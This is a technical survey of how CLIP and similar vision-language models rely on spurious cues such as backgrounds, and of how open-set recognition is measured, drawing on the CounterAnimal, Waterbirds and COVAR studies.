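# Spurious-feature reliance in vision-language models, and simulated classes and reference images as a remedy in open-set classification

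## How a zero-shot classifier decides, and what an open-set test asks

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "hog". Open-set recognition is the harder task of also detecting when a picture belongs to none of them. *LMC* (Qu, Hui and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving, robotics and medical analysis among the fields where mistaking an unknown object for a known one can have severe consequences.

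Many researchers now approach this task with vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from pictures and text together. In zero-shot classification, a VLM sorts pictures into classes that a user names in words, without any training on those classes. This makes a classifier easy to set up. But because the model picks the best match from a list of names, it may mistake something that is not on the list for a listed class because the two share a horn, a beak or a background. Some researchers measure how far VLMs rely on such misleading cues. Others try to counter them, for instance by adding names to the list or by comparing the picture with generated pictures of each class.

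### From a picture to a class name

Most of this research uses CLIP, a VLM that Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and its text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of a picture and its own text pointed in similar directions, while the vectors of mismatched pairs in the batch pointed further apart. CLIP compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

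Classification reuses this matching ability. The user puts each class name into a prompt such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector once, and the classifier reuses those vectors for every picture. The prompt helps because the texts in CLIP's training data are usually full sentences. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it raised accuracy by 1.3% over the bare names. Class names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the text encoder can't distinguish them from the word alone.

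For a picture $x$ and a list of $K$ names, let $s_y(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the vector of the prompt for class $y$. CLIP converts the similarities into probabilities with a function known as softmax:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s_y(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. A small temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between similarities. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ during training, but capped the factor by which it scales similarities at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives CLIP's rule with that factor of 100 built in. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still describes CLIP as choosing the name with the highest cosine similarity.

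Softmax can assign a high probability to one of the listed classes even when the picture belongs to none of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list is bighorn (a wild sheep with large curved horns), hog and tabby cat. A photograph of a bighorn has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 to the three prompts. With the factor of 100, "bighorn" receives 95% of the probability. A photograph of an ox has lower similarities to all three, at 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20, but "bighorn" still receives 94%. The formula depends only on the differences between similarities, so lowering all of them by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

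The probabilities must also add up to 1 across the names on the list, so none can be assigned to a class outside it. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, pointed out that softmax "by construction" cannot output "none of the known classes". They trained a small network to recognise the ten handwritten digits and then tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. Most of the characters received a high probability for some digit. That network was an ordinary supervised classifier, but CLIP has the same final step and the same problem. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tree that a CLIP-like model matches to "bird".

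### What counts as unknown

The idea of an open-set test is older than VLMs. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues, who objected that nearly all vision models of the time assumed a closed set, in which every class that appears at test time has also appeared in training. In an open-set test, the system must reject pictures from outside the known classes and still name the rest correctly.

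Much of the relevant literature uses the term "out-of-distribution detection" rather than "open-set recognition". Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, write that the two differed mainly in how researchers built their tests. Open-set recognition usually splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. The common out-of-distribution test on ImageNet instead draws its unknown pictures from other datasets, which tends to make them easier to spot because they have less in common with the known classes. Miyai and colleagues argue that the boundary has effectively disappeared, since newer out-of-distribution tests also split single datasets. They report that no VLM paper on open-set recognition had appeared at a top venue by June 2024. They missed the LMC paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference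 in 2023 with "open-set object recognition" in its title, so the labels are a poor guide to what a paper is about.

The older definition of an "unknown" class as one absent from training no longer works for a VLM, because it would leave almost nothing to test. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training pairs with 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so the pairs very probably include an ox. Ming and colleagues therefore define the known classes by the task, and Miller and colleagues similarly define an open-set class as one missing from the list of names the model receives.

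Whether a class is unknown therefore depends on the list of names. If the list contains only bighorn, hog and tabby cat, a photograph of an ox is an open-set picture, but it becomes a closed-set picture once the user adds "ox", even though the model has not changed. Adding every noun in the dictionary is not an easy solution, because very long lists cause errors of their own. The definition by Qu and colleagues refers to classes that appeared in training, but LMC involves no training on the known classes, so in practice its closed set is also just the list.

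### Scoring a detector

Systems usually reject unknown pictures by checking the classifier's confidence. A picture's closed-set score is the highest probability of any closed-set class, and the system treats the picture as unknown if that score falls below a threshold. In the invented example, the bighorn scored 95% and the ox 94%. A threshold between the two would separate this pair, but it would also reject bighorns in slightly less clear photographs.

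AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common measure of how well such scores work. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose three known pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown pictures score 0.7 and 0.3. The known picture scores higher in five of the six possible known-unknown pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is five sixths, or about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

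AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we can use it to test whether softmax is worth using. Ming and colleagues find that softmax helps, even though it discards the information that the ox matched every name poorly. Their experiments mostly use a temperature of 1, at which the bighorn would score 34.3% and the ox 34.1%. These scores are nearly equal, but they are in the right order. Ming and colleagues also prove that, if unknown pictures match the names about equally well, softmax with a high enough temperature accepts no more unknown pictures than raw similarity does. Miller and colleagues independently found that softmax helps. They used CLIP's scores on ImageNet to tell correct classifications from pictures whose class was not on the list, and softmax reached an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 72.2% for raw similarity.

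A classifier with a good AUROC can still make many errors at the threshold a system would actually use. FPR95 is the false positive rate, the share of unknown pictures accepted as known, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known pictures. In the example with five pictures, all three known ones have to pass, so the threshold drops to 0.6 and one of the two unknown pictures also passes, giving an FPR95 of 50%. The gap between the two measures can be just as wide in real tests. With 100 ImageNet classes on the list, the method of Ming and colleagues had an average AUROC of 94.48% against four collections of unknown pictures, but its average FPR95 was 32.58%, so about a third of the unknown pictures got through.

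Neither measure checks whether the known pictures receive the right names. A bighorn that the classifier confidently labels "hog" counts as a success, because the system has correctly treated it as known. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) makes this complaint about AUROC and prefers the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced. At each threshold, OSCR sets two rates against each other:

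- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known pictures that receive the right name with a probability at or above the threshold;
- the false positive rate, which is the share of unknown pictures that receive any known name with a probability at or above the threshold.

Papers then usually report the area under the resulting curve. If the classifier misnamed the known picture that scored 0.8, AUROC in the example would stay at 83%, but the area under the OSCR curve would fall to 50%, because only three of the six pairs would contain a correctly named known picture that outscores the unknown one. *GHOST* (2025) cautions that the area under OSCR shares many of AUROC's problems, since it combines all possible thresholds and a working system uses only one.

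When computing OSCR, Qu and colleagues divide each probability by the total for the closed-set classes before comparing it with the threshold. With an ordinary list that total is 1, so the division changes nothing. But if a system has added names to stand in for unknown classes, the division cancels out the probability those names absorbed. For a single softmax, the resulting probabilities are exactly those the original short list would have given. An OSCR figure computed this way and an AUROC figure from the same system can therefore reflect quite different things.

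### Two kinds of misleading cue

These measures show whether a score was correct, but not which part of the image produced it. Identifying that part requires defining "misleading cue" carefully, because the literature uses similar terms for two different ideas.

A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with a class without defining it. Most photographs of polar bears have snow in the background, so snow is useful evidence for "polar bear" even though it isn't part of the bear. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes relying on such correlations as using "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples" but fail on the rest.

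Qu and colleagues call a feature spurious-discriminative if it separates one closed-set class from the others but is shared by some open-set class. In their example, the closed-set classes are bighorn, tabby cat and hog. Horns are a real part of the bighorn and distinguish it from the other two animals. They mislead only because the list is short and animals outside it, such as oxen and gazelles, also have horns. Qu and colleagues show that DIAS, an earlier open-set method, assigns both an ox and a gazelle to the closed set with high probability. This suggests that the horns caused the errors but doesn't prove it, because an ox and a bighorn also both have hooves and a similar build.

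If a classifier is given an image of an ox, and its list of names includes bighorn, tabby cat and hog but not ox, the horns can mislead it into choosing "bighorn". Removing the background would not help, because the horns are part of the animal. Adding "ox" to the list might well help, because the horns would then count in favour of two names instead of one.

The second case is a polar bear standing on grass, with "polar bear" on the list, which makes the picture closed-set. A model that relies on snow may still give "polar bear" a low score, and the system may then reject the picture as unknown or label it as another animal. Adding names to the list cannot fix this, because each new name takes some softmax probability from the names already there and so lowers the score for "polar bear".

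In the third case, the picture is an empty snowfield and the listed classes are polar bear, tabby cat and hog. Snow is a spurious feature because it is not part of the bear. It meets both of Qu and colleagues' conditions, since it distinguishes the polar bear from the cat and the hog, and an unlisted class shares it. Adding "snowfield" to the list would probably stop the system from accepting this picture, which would improve the detection score. But CLIP's vectors would still associate snow with the words "polar bear", and the system would do no better on the picture of the bear on grass. A better detection score therefore does not by itself show that a model relies less on a misleading cue.

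Testing for the second kind of failure requires pictures whose backgrounds researchers control. Sagawa and colleagues built such a dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto scenes of water or land. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, while in the test pictures each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

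The usual measure on Waterbirds is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the dataset reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Waterbirds can reveal reliance on backgrounds, but because the correct label for every test image is on the list, it cannot show how a model would treat an image of something not on the list, such as an ox.

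## CLIP and animals photographed against unusual backgrounds

Some errors on Waterbirds may occur because its images, which show birds pasted onto new backgrounds, look odd. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used ordinary wildlife photographs instead. Their test, CounterAnimal, compares CLIP's accuracy on photographs of the same kind of animal with different natural backgrounds.

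Most earlier tests of this kind were variants of ImageNet, designed around the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP did much better on them than those models, so it seemed to have largely overcome spurious features. Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned other spurious features from its own training data, and that the existing tests did not detect them. In CounterAnimal, as in Waterbirds, the correct name is always among the candidates, so the test measures how often CLIP misnames closed-set pictures.

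### Building the test

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and searched for each one on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife photographs. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal. They manually removed those with wrong labels or damaged pixels, those showing several kinds of object, and those in which the animal was hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then labelled each remaining photograph's background using a short list that includes water, snow, grass, sky, rock and tree.

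In the last step, the researchers selected the photographs for the test. They ran one small CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet names as possible labels, and kept each animal whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became that animal's "easy" group, and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The table shows five of these animals, with the same model's accuracy.

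| Animal | Drop (points) | Easy background | Hard background | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | 45.92 | sky | tree | 87.76% | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | 39.90 | earth | a person's hand | 56.92% | 17.02% |
| Polar bear | 26.71 | snow | grass | 97.62% | 70.91% |
| Black swan | 24.76 | water | earth | 93.63% | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | 24.25 | water | sky | 79.70% | 55.45% |

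Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common but still plausible. But they sorted the backgrounds by accuracy alone, so a hard background is not always an unusual place to find the animal. For the bighorn, the easy background is grass and the hard one is rock, even though wild bighorns spend much of their time on rocky slopes. For the sea lion, the easy background is sand and the hard one is water.

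### How the drop varies between models

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested was less accurate on the hard photographs. The table below shows some of these models. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. The letters after it give the network's size, from B (base) through L, H and G to bigG, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. The accuracies are averages over the 45 animals. The last column, calculated from those accuracies, is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

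| Image encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.36% | 64.24% | 16.12 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 | 2.0 |
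| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.77% | 80.55% | 10.22 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.49 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 1.9 |

Larger models have smaller drops. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, the drop falls from 20.00 points for the smallest in the table to 10.61 for the largest, although it rises slightly from H to G.

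More training data made little difference. Training on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M, reduced the drop in accuracy from 20.94 to 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.59 to 15.96 for ViT-L/14. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the photographs were selected using a model trained on LAION-400M. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset can contain more examples of the same biases.

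Cleaner data appears to help more. With ViT-L/14, training on DataComp-1B or DFN-2B, both strictly filtered for quality, gives drops of about 10 points, compared with about 16 for LAION-2B.

The error ratio is less encouraging. The smallest model in the table gets about 33% of the easy photographs and 63% of the hard ones wrong, while bigG gets 12% and 23% wrong. Both models' error rates nearly double on the hard photographs, and the ratio shows no downward trend as models grow or the data becomes cleaner. Much of the reduction in the accuracy drop therefore comes from larger models identifying animals better against any background.

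Wang and colleagues try to separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on hard photographs with the accuracy predicted from its results on easy ones. They report that their conclusions also hold under this measure. The table gives some support for this. ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's smaller ViT-L/14 have almost the same accuracy on easy photographs, but ViT-H/14 is about 3 points better on hard ones.

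They also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two systems that connect a CLIP image encoder to a large language model. To save computation, they gave these systems only the 20 most confusable names for each animal. From the easy photographs to the hard ones, accuracy fell by 8.26 points for MiniGPT-4 and 9.97 points for LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy was low on both sets; LLaVA-1.5 named 40.06% of the easy photographs and 30.09% of the hard ones correctly. These results are hard to compare with CLIP's because the CLIP figures reported with them are the same as those from the test with 1,000 names, although a shorter list would normally raise accuracy.

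### Why CLIP learns backgrounds

CLIP's training does not separate an animal from its surroundings. If most pictures with "polar bear" in the caption contain snow, snow helps CLIP match them to their captions, and training strengthens the link between snow and those words. Wang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model and an experiment to argue against some researchers' hope that learning from text would make a model more robust than learning from class labels.

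In the mathematical model there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and two backgrounds, $a = +1$ and $a = -1$. Each image-text pair starts from two hidden numbers, one for the animal and one for the background:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim N(y,\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2), \qquad z_{\text{spu}} \sim N(\mu a,\ \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2)$$

The background matches the class ($a = y$) with probability $p$, which is close to 1 in training and one half in the test. The background signal has strength $\mu$ and the animal signal has strength 1. The picture and its caption are both linear mixtures of the two hidden numbers plus noise, so the captions also carry information about the background.

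The encoders are also linear, and a simplified training objective replaces CLIP's own. It rewards similarity between matching pairs, penalises similarity between mismatched pairs and discourages large weights. Under these simplifications, the best encoders weight features by how strongly they vary together across pictures and captions. Snow that regularly appears in pictures captioned "polar bear" therefore gains weight in the same way as the bear itself.

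For test pictures whose background does not match the class, the theorem states that the error rate is at least $1 - \Phi(\kappa_1)$, minus a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

$$\kappa_1 = \frac{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2) - (2\mu p - 1)}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)^2\,\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}$$

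The numerator is the animal's weight, $1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$, minus the background's weight, $2\mu p - 1$. The theorem assumes that $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2)/2$. When $p$ is close to 1, the background's weight is then at least about as large as the animal's, so $\kappa_1$ is about zero or negative and the classifier gets roughly half or more of the mismatched pictures wrong. When the background matches the animal, the two weights are added and accuracy is high.

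Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\sigma_{\text{inv}} = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}} = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ is almost 1. The classifier then gives the animal a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 3. It correctly classifies about 98% of the matching pictures but misclassifies about 66% of the mismatched ones.

The theorem depends heavily on these assumptions. The background must be a stronger signal than the animal and almost always match the class. Real encoders are not linear, and real captions often leave the background out. The theorem shows that contrastive training can fail badly when a spurious feature is strong enough. It does not compare CLIP with a classifier trained on labels, so the claim that CLIP's objective gives no additional robustness depends on the experiment.

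Wang and colleagues built a dataset called ColoredCOCO, with nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In the training pictures, each class appeared on its own colour 80% of the time. In the test pictures, the classes appeared on other classes' colours. They fine-tuned CLIP models with CLIP's own objective, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and the background colour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same image encoders as ordinary supervised classifiers.

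All the fine-tuned models scored above 94% when the colours followed the training pattern. When the colours changed, their accuracy fell to 21% or less, while CLIP models without fine-tuning stayed near 70%. Naming the colour in the caption did not help. With ViT-B/16 and captions that named only the object, CLIP's objective gave 21% accuracy on changed colours, compared with 1.3% for the supervised classifier, but Wang and colleagues consider this too little to count as meaningful robustness. They also tested a version with a perfect language encoder, in case CLIP's poor language encoding was the cause, and found much the same result.

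The experiment supports their claim for fine-tuning on a small, heavily biased dataset. It is weaker evidence about training from scratch on hundreds of millions of varied pairs, and the colours hardly affected models trained that way without fine-tuning.

### A test that a CLIP model selected

Surprisingly, models trained only on ImageNet lose less accuracy on CounterAnimal than many CLIP models do. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet fell by 9.99 points, from 84.97% to 74.98%, compared with 16.52 points for OpenAI's CLIP with the same type of encoder. Wang and colleagues conclude that CounterAnimal captures spurious features specific to CLIP.

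But a CLIP model chose the animals and backgrounds, and some of them probably entered the test because of quirks of that model, or by chance. These cases enlarge the accuracy drop for that model, and to a lesser extent for similar models, but there is no reason for them to enlarge it for ImageNet models. The results show this effect, with a drop of 30.18 points for the selecting model and between 22.22 and 24.20 for the three other CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder. Wang and colleagues biased the selection towards CLIP on purpose to find its weaknesses. This makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the comparison with ImageNet models unfair. If an ImageNet model had chosen the photographs, the ranking might have been reversed.

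The advantage of ImageNet models over CLIP models also shrinks when both do equally well on easy photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on easy photographs, and the ImageNet model scores 4.7 points higher on hard ones. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and VGG-11, an older ImageNet network, both score about 73% on easy photographs, but OpenAI's model does slightly better on hard ones.

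*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) suggests that different kinds of model share many of these weaknesses. It compares 89 models on images with more or fewer of the spurious cues that usually accompany each class. For each class, a model has a gap in accuracy between the images with more cues and those with fewer. These gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so classes that were vulnerable for one model tended to be vulnerable for others.

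*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) includes a small example with the loggerhead turtle, which is also in CounterAnimal. Adding noise to a background region of the photographs reduced accuracy by 73.8 points for ResNet-50, a standard supervised ImageNet network, 53.8 points for a CLIP ViT-B/32, and 30.8 points for an ordinary supervised ViT-B/32. The example covers only one feature of one class, but CLIP's position between the two supervised networks is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking of CLIP against supervised models.

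### What else changes with the background

Even for CLIP alone, the drop on CounterAnimal may not come entirely from backgrounds, because other things change with the background in natural photographs. For example, a flamingo is usually flying when the background is sky and standing when it is water. For the arctic fox and the ptarmigan (a kind of grouse), the easy background is snow and the hard one is grass. Both animals usually turn white in winter and brown in summer, so many of the hard photographs probably show an animal of a different colour.

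*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tries to identify which part of each picture causes CLIP's errors. Its method, CCI, groups image patches that CLIP represents with similar internal vectors, so the water might form one region and the bird another. It then prevents the image encoder from using each region in turn and measures how much the similarity between the picture and the class name falls. A large fall means that the region contributed a lot to the similarity.

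They tested CCI by replacing the pixels it ranked as most important with noise, step by step. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than when seven earlier methods chose the pixels, which suggests that CCI finds regions that matter to the classification.

To diagnose an error, Agarwal and colleagues applied CCI to the wrong class CLIP had predicted and used a separate segmentation tool to outline the objects in the picture. If the regions CCI marked as important overlapped mainly with the background, they classed the error as background-driven. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the correct and predicted classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a black gibbon) do.

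A breakdown of results for a ViT-B/16 model attributes 6.23% of errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% on the hard ones to background reliance. These must be shares of errors rather than of all photographs, although the original wording is unclear. The same breakdown attributes 60.4% on CounterAnimal to confusions between similar classes, which is more than CLIP's total error rate of 32.1% on the easy photographs or 46.6% on the hard ones.

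Agarwal and colleagues stress that the background accounts for nearly the same share of errors in both groups, but the hard photographs produce more errors in total. Background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of all easy photographs (6.23% of 32.1%) and about 3.4% of all hard ones. On this measure, the background explains 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups on CounterAnimal, or only about a tenth.

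This is probably an underestimate, because the method can miss errors that arise when a familiar background is absent. Suppose CLIP relies on snow to recognise polar bears. On grass, the score for "polar bear" falls, and "brown bear" may win because of the animal's shape. CCI then traces the "brown bear" prediction to the animal's body and classes the error as foreground-driven. GPT-4o labels the two bears as similar in appearance, so the error counts as a confusion between similar species, even though CLIP would have given the right answer if there had been snow.

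The shares also leave out correct answers that depend on the background. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly named a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams, because of the water around it.

### Putting the same object in a new place

Waterbirds provides a more direct test by pasting the same birds onto different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of the same birds on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Because the birds are identical, pose and plumage cannot explain these drops of 18.2 and 8.6 points, although the pasting may affect some combinations of bird and background more than others.

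Agarwal and colleagues applied the same idea to a wider range of objects in a dataset called COVAR. They used 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects. They instructed Emu2, an image-editing model, to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds without changing the object, which produced 33,000 pictures. The backgrounds include a desert, a snowy landscape, a railway track and a living room.

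CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

Some of this 23.78-point loss may be due to the editing, since the comparison is with unedited photographs. Emu2 was instructed to leave the object intact, but a generative model can still blur fine scales, change colours or alter an outline. Such damage would matter most for small animals that closely resemble other species, such as the alligator lizard and the water ouzel. A better baseline would be the same photographs after Emu2 had replaced their backgrounds with new but typical ones. Many of the scenes, such as a great white shark in a living room, are also far stranger than anything in CounterAnimal.

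But editing damage cannot explain all the errors. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled CLIP's predictions for each background, they found that it often labeled pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever the object was. Blurred objects alone would not produce train labels in particular. The share of errors that CCI classes as background-driven also rose, from 6.7% on CounterAnimal to 15.6% on the edited pictures. The model misclassified 47.8% of the edited pictures, so background-driven errors affected about 7.5% of them.

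Object size also affects accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues made another version in which an image generator extended the scene around the object, so the object filled less of the picture. The model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the background-driven share of its errors rose to 33.9%. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car once the elephant was smaller. CounterAnimal excludes photographs in which the animal does not fill most of the frame, so it would largely miss this problem.

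Results on COVAR also suggest that using a larger model may not reduce background-driven errors. The ViT-L/14 and the much larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B both made such errors on about 6.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds. The larger model was more accurate overall because it made fewer errors of other kinds. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B did slightly better, at about 5.9%, which fits the finding on CounterAnimal that cleaner data helps.

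### Taking the background away

If backgrounds cause the drop on CounterAnimal, removing them should make the easy and hard photographs about equally difficult. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* using a procedure they call OCCAM. A segmentation model outlines each object. OCCAM then replaces everything outside one outline with grey, crops the picture to the object, enlarges the result and passes it to CLIP.

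For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the two groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are one factor, but that the hard photographs may be harder for other reasons too. The differences in pose and colouring, which remain after the background is removed, are consistent with this.

The procedure has to decide which of the outlined objects is the animal. Rubinstein and colleagues got the 8.5-point gap by choosing the outline for which CLIP gave the correct name the highest probability, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer. When they instead chose the outline for which a group of five CLIP models was least uncertain, the gap was 8.8 points, so using the correct name made little difference here.

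The quality of the outlines matters more. With outlines from another method, FT-Dinosaur, the gap was still 12.7 points, perhaps because these outlines fit the animals less closely and included some background.

Rubinstein and colleagues also cite a result with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as an additional input. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the photographs differ in other ways, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture. The outline only directs its focus, so the background can still influence the answer.

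OCCAM enlarges the animal as well as replacing its surroundings with plain grey, and COVAR shows that CLIP does better with larger objects. If the animals in the hard photographs tended to be smaller, part of the 6.5-point improvement came from enlarging them. On the other hand, a cut-out animal on plain grey is an unusual picture, and we do not know whether this affects both groups equally.

### Ambiguous names

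Some of CLIP's errors may come from the class names. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder to find which visual concepts in CLIP's image encoder contribute to a match. This network breaks CLIP's internal vector for a picture into a few active components out of a possible 30,000. Many components correspond to recognisable things, such as a type of animal or printed text.

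To estimate how much a component contributes, they calculate how the similarity $y$ between the picture and the class name would change if the component's activation $a_j$ were zero:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

They then searched for components that contribute a lot but have little to do with the expected meaning, or that contribute far more to a particular picture than usual. They found hundreds of these surprising components across several CLIP models, including large ones. Many were related to words with several meanings, compound nouns or text visible in the picture.

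Names that include a word for the animal's surroundings are common in CounterAnimal. ImageNet's label for the polar bear starts with "ice bear", and other animals in the test include the water ouzel and the water snake. If "ice" in the name brings in components for ice and snow, the wording could explain some of CLIP's reliance on the background when it classifies polar bears. CLIP predicted "water snake" in one of the errors that Agarwal and colleagues attributed to the background. Repeating the polar bear test with "polar bear" as the only name would show how much the wording matters.

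Dreyer and colleagues also compared CLIP's text prompts with linear classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures how to weight the numbers in CLIP's image vectors. The text prompts were more prone to ambiguity but more robust to spurious correlations in a particular dataset. A linear classifier they trained to detect skin cancer relied on background features of the photographs, and correcting this made it more robust. *Spuriosity Rankings* similarly reports that, on ImageNet, training a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder made the model significantly less robust than CLIP was before.

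These findings need not conflict with the smaller drops of ImageNet models on CounterAnimal, because a linear classifier learns the spurious features of its training data, while CLIP's text prompts rely on those of CLIP's web data. Either can appear more robust, depending largely on which dataset's spurious features the test contains.

### How large the background effect is

The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

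| Comparison | Model | Estimated effect (points) | Main source of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard photographs (Wang and colleagues) | OpenAI ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | 16.5 and 15.1 | Pose, colouring and selection by a CLIP model |
| Background-driven errors on those photographs (Agarwal and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | 1.4 | Misses errors caused by an absent background |
| Gap that disappears with the background (Rubinstein and colleagues) | ViT-L/14 | 6.5 | Also enlarges the animal |
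| Same birds on land and water (*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*) | OpenAI CLIP | 8.6 and 18.2 | Pasted pictures |
| Same objects on 20 edited backgrounds (Agarwal and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | 23.8 | Editing damage and implausible scenes |

For CounterAnimal, the removal test probably gives the best estimate, because it measures the effect of changing the background. Its results suggest that backgrounds cause a little under half of the drop for ViT-L/14, or about 6 or 7 of the 15 points. The larger figures for Waterbirds and COVAR do not contradict this, since both tests place objects in scenes where a photographer would rarely find them. How much CLIP depends on backgrounds varies greatly with the class, the size of the object and how unusual the scene is.

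## False recognition when the right class is not on the list

CounterAnimal and COVAR test CLIP on objects whose names are on its list. Other experiments leave the right name out and measure how often a system accepts a wrong one.

### Familiar backgrounds without the bird

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this error in ordinary supervised classifiers. They distinguished unknown pictures that share only the background of a known class, such as a boat on water when the known classes are waterbirds and landbirds, from those that share neither background nor object, such as a cat indoors.

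To control how well the background predicted the type of bird, they trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of waterbirds were on water and the same share of landbirds were on land. At 50%, which they call a correlation of 0.5, the background carries no information about the type of bird.

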